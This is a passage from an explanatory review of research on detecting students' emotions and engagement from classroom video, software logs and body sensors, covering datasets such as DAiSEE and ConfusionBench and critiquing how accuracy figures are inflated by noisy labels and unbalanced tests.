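These differences are small, and observed days may have been unusual in other ways, for example because the class was in the computer lab. The detectors were also trained on earlier BROMP labels, so the comparison probably misses anything the protocol misses.

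Liu and colleagues see two possible explanations. Students may actually concentrate more when another adult is present, so the labels would be accurate for that lesson but would overstate concentration in ordinary ones. Or students may hide frustration and pretend to focus, so some of the labels would be wrong. The use of log data makes pure pretence somewhat less likely, because looking focused does not change what a student clicks. Either way, a school that compares classes by engagement should not compare observed lessons with unobserved ones.

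### Crowd workers and DAiSEE

Trained observers are expensive, so large video datasets often rely on online workers. *DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) used workers on the CrowdFlower platform to rate ten-second webcam clips of students who had watched one educational and one recreational video. Ten workers rated each clip on DAiSEE's four scales. In early trials, unsure workers had often chosen "neutral", so the researchers removed that option to make them take a position. As a result, the finished data don't distinguish forced guesses from confident judgements.

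To find careless workers, two teams of three psychologists agreed on labels for 1,157 of the clips. The researchers then discarded the votes of every worker whose agreement with the psychologists, measured by weighted kappa, was below 0.5. This reduced the typical clip from ten votes to four. The researchers also dropped clips with fewer than four votes as unusable, which cut the dataset from 12,583 clips to 9,068.

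The Dawid–Skene algorithm combined the remaining votes. It estimates the correct label for each clip, uses those labels to estimate how often each worker is wrong, gives more weight to the more accurate workers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works well when workers make different mistakes. If most of them mistake a thoughtful frown for confusion, the algorithm will treat their agreement as evidence that the label is correct.

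The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the videos, which Gupta and colleagues present as evidence of high quality. This probably overstates the labels' quality, since the researchers had already used the psychologists' answers to choose which workers to keep. In a second check, a majority of ten people agreed with the label on 84 of 100 videos, but they were shown the label and asked whether it was right, which is easier than choosing one.

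The labels are also uneven. Workers rated engagement as high or very high in 94.3% of the clips and frustration as very low in 77%. Gupta and colleagues report a model that separates engaged from disengaged students with 94.6% accuracy, but a program that always answered "engaged" would do almost as well. Their best model for frustration reached 79.1%, about two points better than always answering "very low". *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) reports that only 4 of the 1,784 clips in the official test set have the lowest engagement rating, so a model's score on the most disengaged students depends on those four clips.

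Researchers disagree about the quality of DAiSEE's labels. *CMOSE* (2023), which introduces a competing dataset with labellers trained by psychologists, notes that earlier studies have questioned them. *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025) calls them consistent and high-quality. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) uses DAiSEE's labels to train engagement models, as many projects still do.

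### ConfusionBench

In *ConfusionBench*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better test of confusion from DAiSEE's videos. They argue that some clips labelled as confused show no sign of confusion, and that a single label for ten seconds is too coarse when a frown may last only one or two. They therefore cut the videos into two-second clips and screened them in several rounds.

Two vision-language models, which take in video and answer in words, screened the clips first. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, picked out 609 of the original ten-second clips. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model from Google, then judged each of their 3,045 two-second pieces five times and marked 1,348 as confused. Two researchers checked these against a list of visible signs. The most important were AU4, the lowered brow, and AU7, the tightened eyelid, especially together. Tight lips, a hand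 on the chin and a forward lean counted as supporting evidence, and a smile usually ruled a clip out. The researchers kept the 301 clips on which they fully agreed.

Two experts in facial expression and human cognition then judged whether each clip showed signs of confusion. They said yes to 224, no to 31, and were unsure about 46. Even after three rounds of screening, the experts did not confirm confusion in about a quarter of the clips.

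The final test contains the 224 confirmed clips and 226 clips without confusion. The 226 are the 31 rejected clips and 195 that the researchers chose because they showed none of the signs on the list. The test leaves out the 46 doubtful clips, although a classroom camera would often record such cases.

Nobody asked the students whether they were confused, so a student who was lost but kept a still face would be labelled "not confused", and one who frowned in concentration could be labelled "confused". A high score therefore shows that a model's labels match those based on a particular list of facial and bodily signs, which may or may not be a good guide to confusion.

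Dong and colleagues tested the two models that had done the screening.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

A program that labelled every clip "confused" would get an F1 of 0.66 on this test, so Qwen's 0.63 is poor. Gemini's 0.81 is clearly better, but the test favours its recall. The experts saw each confirmed clip only because Gemini had already labelled it confused, so the test contains no confusion that Gemini missed in the screening. Gemini's precision depends on the share of clips that show confusion, which is half in this test. It wrongly flagged about 29% of the clips without confusion. If only 5% of clips in a real lesson showed confusion, the same error rates would make about six in seven alerts false.

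The researchers also rebuilt ten five-minute videos and marked when each episode of confusion began and ended. They marked 101 episodes, and Gemini reported 201. Only 77 of Gemini's episodes matched a marked one, even though an overlap of a tenth of the combined length counted as a match. Much of the excess comes from Gemini splitting long episodes into pieces. In one video, the researchers marked the whole five minutes as a single episode, and Gemini reported 22. Over all ten videos, Gemini labelled slightly less time as confused than the researchers did. A teacher's chart that counted episodes would therefore show twice as much confusion as the researchers saw. A chart of total time would look about right, but the moments labelled as confused would often be wrong.

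### What wrong labels do to an accuracy figure

Every wrong label can turn a detector's correct answer into an apparent mistake or the reverse. The simplest case has two categories, with a detector and a labeller who make unrelated mistakes. If the detector is right about the student a share $a$ of the time and the labels are wrong a share $e$ of the time, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

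If there are only two possible labels and errors are independent, a detector that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time when tested against labels that are wrong 20% of the time. The detector and the label are both right 72% of the time, and they agree because both are wrong another 2% of the time.

Labelling errors do more damage when the emotion is rare. Suppose students are frustrated in 50 of 1,000 moments. The labellers catch 40 of these, but they also mistake 38 of the other 950 moments for frustration, an error rate of only 4%. Almost half of their 78 "frustrated" labels are wrong. A perfect detector would flag the 50 true cases. Scored against these labels, it would match 40 and appear to have raised 10 false alarms and missed 38 cases. Its accuracy would be 95.2%, only three percentage points above the 92.2% of a program that never reported frustration.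 Its F1 would be about 0.63 and its kappa 0.60.

Unrelated labelling mistakes make a good detector look worse than it is, but mistakes that the detector shares with the labellers make it look better. If labellers regularly take a scowl of concentration for confusion, a detector trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and each repeated mistake will be counted as correct. If a detector agrees with the labels 95% of the time, and the labels are right 80% of the time, then with two categories the detector can be right about the student at most 85% of the time and possibly only 75%. More training data labelled with the same habits would raise the detector's agreement with the labels without making the labels more accurate.

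One remedy is to find doubtful labels and give them less weight. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, had a vision-language model answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each video, on matters such as gaze, posture and distractions. They first trained their detectors on the clips where the model agreed with the human label, then added the rest with softer labels, which can divide the probability between neighbouring levels of engagement. On EngageNet, a large engagement dataset, this raised results by at most 1.21 percentage points. When the model and the human label disagree, the method cannot determine whether the label is wrong or the model misread the clip, and the model matched at most about 45% of EngageNet's human labels.

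Any published score can be judged against how well the labellers agreed with each other. AutoTutor's two judges could see the whole session and reached a kappa of 0.31 at the fixed stops. If a detector matched one of those judges with a kappa of 0.7 on similar moments, the most likely explanations would be that its test contained mostly obvious expressions or that it had learned that judge's habits.

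## Reading faces and posture on camera

A camera-based detector learns from labels like these and then has to assign them to students it has not seen before. Most such detectors find the face, measure it, summarise the measurements over several seconds and pick a category.

### From video to category

A small neural network searches each frame and draws a box around anything that looks like a face, with a confidence score. The software discards the low-scoring boxes, then crops and resizes the rest. A student whose face it misses gets no reading. Nguyen and colleagues chose a face finder for their Vietnamese classrooms that takes 0.02 seconds per image and runs on a small computer in the room. A more accurate one took 2.23 seconds, too slow to follow a live class.

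Some systems then measure action units, the individual movements of the face. A program called CERT uses edges and textures in the cropped face to estimate, frame by frame, how likely it is that each of about 20 movements is present. *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-enabled Classrooms* (Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) reports that CERT was right about 90.1% of the time on posed expressions and 79.9% on spontaneous ones. Some people's eyebrows look raised even at rest, so researchers may need to correct for each person's normal face.

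Other systems use a convolutional neural network that learns what to measure. *Emotion recognition for enhanced learning*, by Salloum, Alomari and colleagues, describes a typical one from 2025. Its input is a greyscale image 48 pixels square. The first layer slides 32 small filters across the image to detect simple patterns such as edges. Two more layers, with 64 and 128 filters, respond to textures and then to larger features of the face. The last layer gives seven probabilities that add up to 1, one for each basic emotion and one for neutral. Training adjusts the filters to raise the probability of the labelled emotion. Since the designers don't specify which movements matter, the network can use anything in the images that tends to go with a label, including the lighting or the student's identity.

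A single frame is weak evidence of emotion, because a brow may drop for a moment for many reasons. Bosch and colleagues therefore summarised the seconds before each observation by the maximum, median and standard deviation of each action unit. For AU4, the lowered brow, these describe the strongest frown, the typical frown and how much the brow moved. They did the same for body movement, estimated from the share of pixels that differed from the preceding frames. A three-second window worked best for delight and a 12-second window for confusion, probably because delight passes more quickly.

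In the last step, a classifier turns the numbers into a category. It can miss rare states. If 96% of the training examples are not bored, a classifier can be 96% accurate on them by never reporting boredom. Bosch and colleagues dealt with this by creating artificial examples of the rare state, each a blend of two similar real ones. The detectors then found more of the real cases but also raised more false alarms.

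### Which movements go with which state

Software can only read states that show on the face. McDaniel and colleagues tested which learning-centred states do. They chose 212 moments from the AutoTutor videos on which both trained judges had agreed, covering boredom, confusion, delight, frustration and neutral. Two other coders, who did not know the labels, watched the three or four seconds before each moment and recorded the action units they saw. The coders agreed on the movements much better than the judges had agreed on emotions at the fixed stops, with an average kappa of 0.72 against 0.31.

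McDaniel and colleagues then fitted a formula that guessed the state from seven of the action units.

| State | Movements linked to it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Delight | Raised lip corners (AU12), tightened eyelids (AU7), parted lips, dropped jaw | 0.65 |
| Confusion | Lowered brow (AU4), tightened eyelids (AU7), no smile | 0.41 |
| Boredom | Little movement, much like neutral | 0.12 |
| Neutral | Little movement | 0.12 |
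| Frustration | A slight tendency to smile (AU12) | −0.07 |

The formula classified 49.1% of the moments correctly, while a program that always answered "confusion" would have classified 28% correctly. Nearly all of the formula's success came from delight and confusion, and it did no better than guessing on frustration.

McDaniel and colleagues suggest that frustrated students may smile to hide a feeling people do not like to show. Bosch and colleagues cite a later laboratory study in which people smiled in 90% of cases of real frustration but only 10% of cases of acted frustration. A detector trained on acted expressions might therefore mistake a frustrated student for a delighted one.

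The study was small, with 26 moments of boredom, and it made the task easier by using moments that two judges had noticed and agreed on. McDaniel and colleagues do not describe testing the formula on students it had not been fitted to. They also left out flow because judges seldom picked it at these moments, although classroom observers record engaged concentration more than anything else. The poor result for boredom is still informative because people had coded the faces by hand. If a bored face and a neutral face make the same movements, measuring those movements more accurately will not separate them. Software would need other evidence, such as where the student is looking or how they are sitting.

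### A school computer lab

For *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild* (2015), Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues moved this work from the laboratory to a public school in the south-eastern United States. They used $30 webcams fixed to the computers to record 137 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, playing Physics Playground, a game in which players draw ramps and levers to move a ball. The pupils could talk, fidget and look at each other's screens, and some used their phones. Observers trained in BROMP walked round and labelled the pupils' affective states, and the researchers used those labels to train a separate detector for each state.

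The table gives the results, with the detailed error rates from the 2016 paper. The precision column follows from the other figures.

| State | Share of observations | AUC | Recall | Other observations wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 4.1% | 0.61 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Confusion | 2.7% | 0.65 | 42% | 25% | 4% |
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.87 | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| Engaged concentration | 74.7% | 0.68 | 66% | 39% | 83% |
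| Frustration | 14.3% | 0.63 | 59% | 37% | 21% |

Every AUC is above 0.5, the chance level, which was an achievement in a noisy room. But the precision column shows that an alert would give a teacher little information. The chance that a pupil was bored was about 4% before a boredom alert and about 6% after one. Even for delight, eight or nine alerts in ten were wrong. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the detector would then miss more bored pupils.

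Bosch and colleagues concluded that the time was right for software that responds to pupils' feelings. That may be fair for a response that does no harm when it is wrong, such as an optional hint, but it is hard to defend for anything that singles out a pupil.

They tested their detectors more carefully than most researchers do. They trained on two-thirds of the pupils, tested on the rest and repeated this 150 times with different random splits, so every result is for pupils the detector had not seen. To check whether the detectors worked on a different day, they trained on one day's data and tested on different pupils from the other day. The average AUC for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration was 0.627, against 0.640 when both sets of pupils came from the same day. Training on five class periods and testing on the other two lowered the average by about two points. All the data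 came from one school and one game, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work in another school or with other software.

The researchers tried 14 kinds of classifier and several window lengths for each state and reported the best combination, which tends to make results look a little better than they would be in use. But the BROMP observers could also hear the pupils and see their screens. This lowers the scores, because a detector that uses only the face and body cannot match a label based on something the pupil said.

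The detectors mostly relied on different signs from those found in the laboratory. Delight showed up in large body movements, nodding and raised cheeks. Bored pupils moved more than others and turned their heads from side to side, perhaps to look at their neighbours' screens. Confused pupils also turned their heads, and their brows rose more. McDaniel and colleagues had found a lowered brow and a tightened eyelid in confused students, but neither was among the ten features that the confusion detector used most. Before training, the detector's developers removed features that overlapped heavily with others, which may be why the brow is missing, but the difference is a reason for caution. Dong and colleagues built their ConfusionBench test around the lowered brow and tightened eyelid.

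These results are ten years old, and the face-reading software behind them is no longer publicly available. They are still useful mainly for their test design and complete error rates, which let a reader work out how likely an alert is to be correct.

### Looking at more than the face

A student's face alone often does not show what the student is doing. Zhao and colleagues found that students who seemed to be studying when only their face or upper body was visible could be seen using a phone or playing with their fingers in the full picture. Their RAER recordings include the students' surroundings, and they built a detector that uses those surroundings.

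The detector relies on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For each frame, it passes two images through CLIP, the cropped face and the full frame. It combines each series over time and merges the two into one list of 512 numbers, $v$. It also has a written description of each of the five categories, which CLIP turns into a list of the same length, $t_k$. The probability of category $k$ is

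$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\cos(t_k, v)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(t_j, v)}}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The category whose description is closest to the video wins.

Zhao and colleagues compared models by average recall, the share of real cases found in each of the five categories, averaged across them. Guessing would score 20%. Older video networks scored between 44% and 51%. CLIP scored 61.2% with the face alone, about 58% with the full frame alone, and 68.0% with both. The biggest gain was for distraction, where recall rose from 51% to 70%. The full frame alone did badly on enjoyment and confusion, probably because the face takes up so little of the picture.

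The people who labelled RAER also saw the students' surroundings, so it is not surprising that a detector that sees them too matches the labels better than one that doesn't. A phone in the hand is a good sign that a student is distracted, but the student might be looking up a formula.

The 68% also comes from fairly clear footage. Zhao and colleagues left out students whose heads were badly hidden. Teachers cut the recordings into clips wherever they noticed a change of emotion, and the researchers kept only clips on which two sets of labels were consistent. The score also depends heavily on a few clips of the rarest state, confusion, which makes up 1.4% of RAER, or about 37 clips. The 20% of clips set aside for testing would include only about seven of these. Average recall gives each category equal weight, so those seven clips account for a fifth of the score, and getting one more right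 would add almost three percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the detector on a smaller collection of videos of primary pupils aged about ten. Trained only on the university students in RAER, it had an average recall of 41%. It found 75% of tired pupils and 64% of distracted ones, but only 10% of those enjoying themselves and none of the confused ones. Further training on videos of primary pupils raised the average to 61%, but the detector still found no confused pupils. The researchers call this strong generalisation. That is reasonable for tiredness and distraction, which show in what the body does, but there is no evidence of it for confusion.

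### Asking a vision-language model

The detectors described so far all had to learn from labelled examples. A newer approach, called a *zero-shot* test, gives a general vision-language model a picture and a question about it, with no further training. Because the model can already recognise a yawn or a frown, a school would not need to collect or label its own video.

*Using Vision Language Models to Detect Students' Academic Emotion through Facial Expressions* (2025) tested two free models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 5,000 images of Asian students watching teaching videos. The images were labelled confused, distracted, happy, tired or neutral, with 1,000 in each category. The prompt defined each category by visible signs, such as frowning for confusion or looking away from the screen for distraction, and asked for a one-word reply. Llama labelled about 51% of the images correctly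 and Qwen about 55%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Scores differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Both models recognised happy students well, with F1 scores of 0.92 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. On confusion, Qwen scored 0.65 and Llama 0.27. Llama identified only about 20 of the 1,000 distracted students, and Qwen about 10. Both were right whenever they answered "distracted", but they gave that answer far too rarely.

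A 2026 benchmark, *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, tested five models on the harder task of rating individual students' engagement on DAiSEE's four-point scale, using one frame from the middle of each of 300 clips. The best result was 39% accuracy with a kappa of 0.10. Always choosing the second-highest level would have given 35% accuracy.

The models mostly gave the same answer whatever the picture showed. One put all 300 students at the second-highest level, and no model put more than 5% at the highest level, where 35% of them belonged. The wording of the prompt affected the answers more than the student in the picture did. LLaVA, an open model, classified about 5% of the images correctly when the prompt listed only the four levels, and about 39% when it had to describe the student before answering. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question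 three times, its answers all matched for 68% of the images. When they asked it to describe the student first, it refused about 98% of the time on the grounds that it does not describe individuals from photographs. Their software counted each refusal as the second-highest level, so GPT-4o's 36% accuracy with this prompt is almost meaningless.

The poor performance may be partly due to DAiSEE's crowdsourced labels and the use of a single frame. But the labels do carry some signal, since a detector trained on them has reached a kappa of 0.37.

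The same models did much better on whole classrooms, with CLIP reaching a kappa of 0.60 and GPT-4o 0.58 on 1,168 pictures of classes. The researchers suggest that software should assess the whole class before individual students. Much of the success is explained by how they made the labels. They scored each visible student's behaviour (3 for a raised hand, 2 for reading or writing, 1 for leaning over the desk, and 0 for using a phone or bowing the head) and averaged the scores. GPT-4o's best prompt listed the same behaviours and scores, so the model was mostly recognising raised hands and open books, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising interest.

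Even simple actions can be hard for models to tell apart. In *Context Matters* (2026), the best zero-shot model named the right classroom action in about 24 of 46 clips. The paper attributes this to the model's training on general web videos, which does not teach the difference between a student reading and a student writing. Vedernikov and colleagues' models also struggled to identify EngageNet's engagement levels, with accuracy between 23% and 40% depending on the model and the number of images it saw. One model's 26-billion-parameter version did worse on video than its 8-billion-parameter version.

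Most of these tests used models that were already old by 2026, so they show what a school could have expected from a free or cheap model. A stronger one may well do better. On ConfusionBench, where visible signs decided the labels, Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled about 80% of the clips correctly and Qwen3-VL-4B about 69%. Stronger models should be better at seeing a frown or a phone, but that will help least with states such as boredom, which barely showed on the faces that McDaniel and colleagues coded.

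### Why 88% and 95% are not comparable

Salloum and colleagues report 95% accuracy and Nguyen and colleagues 88%, both much higher than any of the figures above. However, these studies measure different things from the others.

| Study | What the software had to judge | Test on people not used for training | Result | Always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | Five states in 212 clear moments | Not described | 49% accuracy | 28% |
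| Bosch and colleagues | One state against the rest, in a school lab | Yes | AUC 0.61 to 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five states in real study settings | Mostly | 68% average recall | 20% |
| *Using Vision Language Models* | Five states in 5,000 webcam images | No training | 51% and 55% accuracy | 20% |
| *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* | Four engagement levels in 300 webcam frames | No training | 39% accuracy at best | 35% |
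| Salloum and colleagues | Seven expressions in public face pictures | Not described | 95% accuracy | Not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four states of a whole class | Not described | 88% accuracy | Not reported |

Salloum and colleagues write about detecting students' emotions, but they tested no students. Their pictures come mainly from FER2013, a public set of 35,887 small grey face images labelled with the basic emotions or neutral. It has no categories for boredom, confusion or concentration. Each label names the expression in the picture, and the dataset doesn't record what the person felt. A network could label every picture correctly and still be useless for finding a bored student. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, filmed real lessons in three schools.

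If a student appears in both the training and test material, a network can score well by recognising the student and repeating their usual label. This is a problem for both papers, and a realistic worry. In the 2026 benchmark, CLIP grouped the 300 webcam frames by person and background, with all the engagement levels mixed together in each group. Bosch and colleagues kept the pupils in the training and test material strictly apart, and Zhao and colleagues tried to do the same.

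Nguyen and colleagues describe no such separation. They compared 15,625 combinations of weights for the seven emotions and chose among the best by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the labelled video for testing. This is sensible, but the video set aside could still show the same lesson and the same faces as the rest. They also tuned the cut-off points on the labelled video, and they don't describe a final test on a class or school that wasn't used in the tuning.

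Salloum and colleagues rotated, shifted, zoomed and flipped the pictures to make extra training examples, and they describe doing this before splitting the pictures into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they worked in that order, the test set could contain altered versions of training pictures. Elsewhere they write that the test pictures were unseen, so the order is uncertain. They also seem to have used the test pictures to decide when to stop training, because they describe the curve that guided this decision as performance on the test data.

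Balanced tests, in which every category is equally common, also raise scores, though neither Salloum nor Nguyen and colleagues report balancing theirs. If half the observations in the school lab had been of bored pupils, the boredom detector would have had a precision of 62% instead of 6%, with the same recall and false-alarm rates. The set of 5,000 webcam images is balanced, like ConfusionBench, so a model's reports of confusion would be right less often in a real class than in that test.

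Labels that people assign by looking at the face also make the task easier, because the picture contains everything needed for the right answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, for example, psychologists accepted a smile as genuine happiness only if the eye muscles had also moved. The network's 84.3% accuracy on single faces mainly shows how well it learned rules of this kind.

The 88% is for judgements of the class as a whole. Annotators watched five minutes of a lesson and called the class active if more than 60% of the visible students were speaking, raising their hands or working together, and disengaged if more than 25% were inattentive. Mistakes about individual faces can partly cancel out in a judgement about the whole room. Smoothing the class score over time also raised the F1 from 0.74 to 0.86. The system was weakest on disengaged classes, at 78.5%, which are the ones a teacher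 would most want to know about. Nguyen and colleagues consider it reliable enough for managing a class but not for decisions about individual students, and they accept that a face it labels angry or sad may belong to a student working hard on a difficult problem.

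## Reading clicks, body sensors and combined signals

A *sensor-free detector* uses only educational software's log of each answer, pause, hint request and page opened, so a school that already has the software needs no extra equipment. Botelho, Baker and Heffernan note in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* that cameras and body sensors are hard to bring into classrooms on a large scale, for political and financial reasons.

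### Building a detector from clicks

In *Expert Feature-Engineering vs. Deep Neural Networks*, Jiang, Bosch and colleagues built detectors for Betty's Brain, a program in which pupils learn science by teaching a virtual character called Betty. Pupils draw a map of causes and effects, such as cold temperatures leading to heat loss, and Betty uses it to answer quiz questions. Ninety-three sixth-graders at a public school in the south-eastern United States spent four lessons mapping climate change while two BROMP observers recorded their emotions and, separately, whether they were off task.

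The first step was to match the time of each observation with the software's log, which held 146,141 actions. This gave 5,212 observations with a known emotion or behaviour, about 56 per pupil. The researchers then cut out the 20-second clip of the log that went with each observation and described it with 249 numbers, or *features*, of three kinds:

- 123 counts, durations and ratios, such as the time spent looking at the map or the number of quizzes Betty had taken. There were 41 of these measures, and the researchers calculated each one for the 20-second clip, for all the pupil's work so far, and for all the work so far divided by the time elapsed.
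- 90 features for sequences of three actions, such as reading a page, adding a concept and then adding a link. Pupils produced 2,228 different sequences, and the researchers kept the 30 that occurred more than 200 times.
- 36 features that depended on a cut-off, such as the number of long pauses after adding a link. To decide how long a "long" pause was, the researchers tried different cut-offs and chose the one that correlated best with pupils' scores on a test after the lessons.

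The researchers trained a separate detector for each state, mostly using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They copied examples of rare states in the training data until those states were as common as the rest. To test the detectors on pupils who were not in the training data, they split the pupils into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

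The table gives the AUC for each detector, alongside the best neural network that the researchers trained for the same state.

| State | Share of observations | Hand-built features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 78.0% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Confusion | 6.0% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Frustration | 4.6% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Boredom | 4.2% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
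| Off-task behaviour | 10.2% | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The detectors found off-task behaviour more easily than any emotion, probably because a pupil who has stopped working leaves obvious gaps in the log. Scores for detecting confusion were barely above the chance level of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues suggest that confused pupils may not use Betty's Brain differently from other pupils. A pupil who reads the same page three times may be confused or just thorough. The researchers also point out that earlier detectors for Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program, did better. In most tutoring software an answer is right or wrong, so the log shows when a pupil is struggling, but pupils can build a good map in Betty's Brain in many ways.

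The scores may also overstate how much the log reveals about feelings, because BROMP observers can see the pupil's screen and may label any pupil who keeps failing as frustrated, even one who enjoys a hard problem. In the Crystal Island study, *Says Who?* found that the log features that best predicted pupils' own reports differed from those that best predicted observers' labels.

Pupils who feel the same emotion may also act differently. In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) found that pupils who responded to emotions less constructively, such as by wandering aimlessly through a learning game, tended to have lower knowledge and motivation. A detector that treats wandering as a sign of boredom might therefore miss bored pupils who keep working, and these pupils may know more than those who wander.

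### What deep learning adds

Designing 249 features takes time and expert knowledge, but neural networks can learn their own features. For Betty's Brain, the researchers gave the networks the last 60 seconds of the log in three-second steps. Each step had a 1 or 0 for whether the pupil had done each of nine kinds of action. The best networks were *recurrent*, which means they read the steps in order and carry information forward from one to the next. Their average AUC was 0.640, against 0.634 for the hand-built features. They were better on delight and off-task behaviour and worse on frustration. Such small differences could easily be chance, especially as the researchers reported the best version of each approach for each state.

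Deep learning appeared to help more on ASSISTments, the mathematics platform. Botelho and colleagues used 7,663 BROMP observations of 646 students at six schools. They kept the 204 features that earlier researchers had designed. These were the average, minimum, maximum and total, over a 20-second clip, of 51 measures of each action, such as how the student responded, how long they took and whether they used hints. Botelho and colleagues trained recurrent networks on each student's clips in order, starting a new sequence wherever observations were more than five minutes apart, and tested the networks on students left out of the training.

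The average AUC rose from 0.66 for the best earlier detector to between 0.77 and 0.78, but the average kappa fell from 0.25 to about 0.2. The table shows the results for the network with the highest kappa.

| State | Approximate share of clips | AUC | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | 80% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Boredom | 12% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Frustration | 4% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Confusion | 4% | 0.72 | 0.09 |

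The network usually gave confused students higher scores than the others, so its AUC was good, but the fixed cut-off of 0.5 flagged students poorly and lowered kappa. A different cut-off for each emotion might recover some of the gain. Copying sequences that contained rare states, which is meant to help with this kind of problem, made the results worse, and kappa for confusion fell to −0.01, slightly worse than chance.

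Sensor-free detectors are easier to apply to many students than to make accurate for each one. *Time to Scale* tested models for tens of thousands of students over a school year, using actions common to many platforms, such as watching a video or taking a quiz. The correlation between the models' predictions and the emotion labels averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. A model trained on algebra students also worked on 28,458 geometry students on the same platform. A correlation of 0.25 is too low to decide whether a particular student needs help, but it can be useful for comparing lessons across thousands of students, because individual errors partly cancel out.

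### Heart rate, skin conductance and posture

Body sensors pick up changes that students can't easily hide. A skin conductance sensor passes a tiny current across the skin, which conducts better when it is sweaty. The nervous system activates the sweat glands when a person is alert or stressed, and also when they are hot. A chest strap measures heart rate from the heart's electrical signal, while a fitness tracker shines light into the wrist and detects changes in blood flow. Heart rate rises with stress and excitement, but also with physical activity such as climbing stairs.

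Both signals mainly measure arousal and show little about whether the feeling is pleasant or what it is about. A student's heart may beat faster from anxiety about a test, anger at the software or delight at solving a problem. Low arousal is also ambiguous, since a bored student and a calm one may produce the same readings. To tell these emotions apart, software needs other evidence, such as the student's facial expression or whether the last answer was right.

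Researchers have nevertheless found some connections between sensor readings and particular emotions. *Explicit metrics for implicit emotions* (2024) compared sensor readings with the emotions that 44 university students reported during mathematics tasks. It concluded that the level of skin conductance, the number of sudden rises in it, and several measures of eye movement and blinking may help to distinguish emotions. The study also measured skin temperature but didn't list it among the useful signals.

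Sensor data also cannot show whether a feeling is related to the lesson. *Says Who?* notes that skin conductance may pick up emotions from students' social lives. BROMP observers skip a pupil who is clearly upset about something that happened with a friend, but a wristband would record the reaction.

A pressure-sensitive chair records how a student's weight is distributed, and software can use this to estimate whether the student is leaning forward, leaning back or fidgeting. Bosch, Chen and colleagues, in *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, describe a 2005 study in which Kapoor and Picard used such a chair, a camera and software logs to tell whether a student was very interested, less interested or taking a break. Predictions from the chair alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 52% by chance, and predictions from all the signals together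 were right 87% of the time. The chair may have done so well partly because leaning and fidgeting are fairly direct signs of taking a break.

Body sensors may add little to what mouse tracking already provides. In *The Frustrometer* (Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues, 2026), 14 students answered questions using interactive charts while wearing a chest strap and a skin conductance sensor. The study also tracked their eyes, heads and mouse movements. A neural network that used all the signals detected whether a student was stuck with about 70% accuracy. Most of the useful information came from mouse and eye movements, while heart rate and skin conductance gave limited information. Mouse data alone worked almost as well as all the signals together.

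The study had few participants. Being stuck is a problem with a task, though it may lead to frustration, so it's not surprising that a student's movements around the task revealed more than their pulse. The 70% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Ellemose and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 50%, but they also report an F1 of 0.77, which suggests that one category made up at least half the test data and perhaps much more. The true baseline may therefore be well above 50%.

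### Wearables in daily life

Studies of wearable devices often report high accuracy. *Affect Detection from Wearables in the "Real" Wild* (D'Mello and Booth, 2023) cites reviews in which stress detectors were right between 60% and 99% of the time. D'Mello and Booth were also members of teams in a much harder test, the MOSAIC programme, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services.

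The Tesserae team followed 757 office workers for a year, using a fitness tracker, a phone app, Bluetooth beacons and Facebook posts. The TILES team followed 212 hospital workers for ten weeks, using a fitness tracker, a shirt that measured heart rate and breathing, and a device that recorded speech patterns. For at least two months, participants answered a short daily survey about their mood, stress and anxiety. They also completed longer questionnaires about how they usually felt.

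An independent team held back the answers of 20% to 40% of the participants, and the researchers had to predict those answers from sensor data alone. Every answer counted, even if the sensors had recorded nothing at the time. The target was a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and answers or, for daily feelings, the equivalent of explaining 25% of the variation. D'Mello and Booth compare this to an AUC of 0.8.

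None of the three teams predicted emotions well. In both Tesserae and TILES, predictions had a correlation of no more than 0.16 with people's usual levels of positive emotion, negative emotion and anxiety. They explained at most 1% of the variation in day-to-day changes in these three. They did slightly better on daily stress, explaining 1% of the variation in Tesserae and 3% in TILES.

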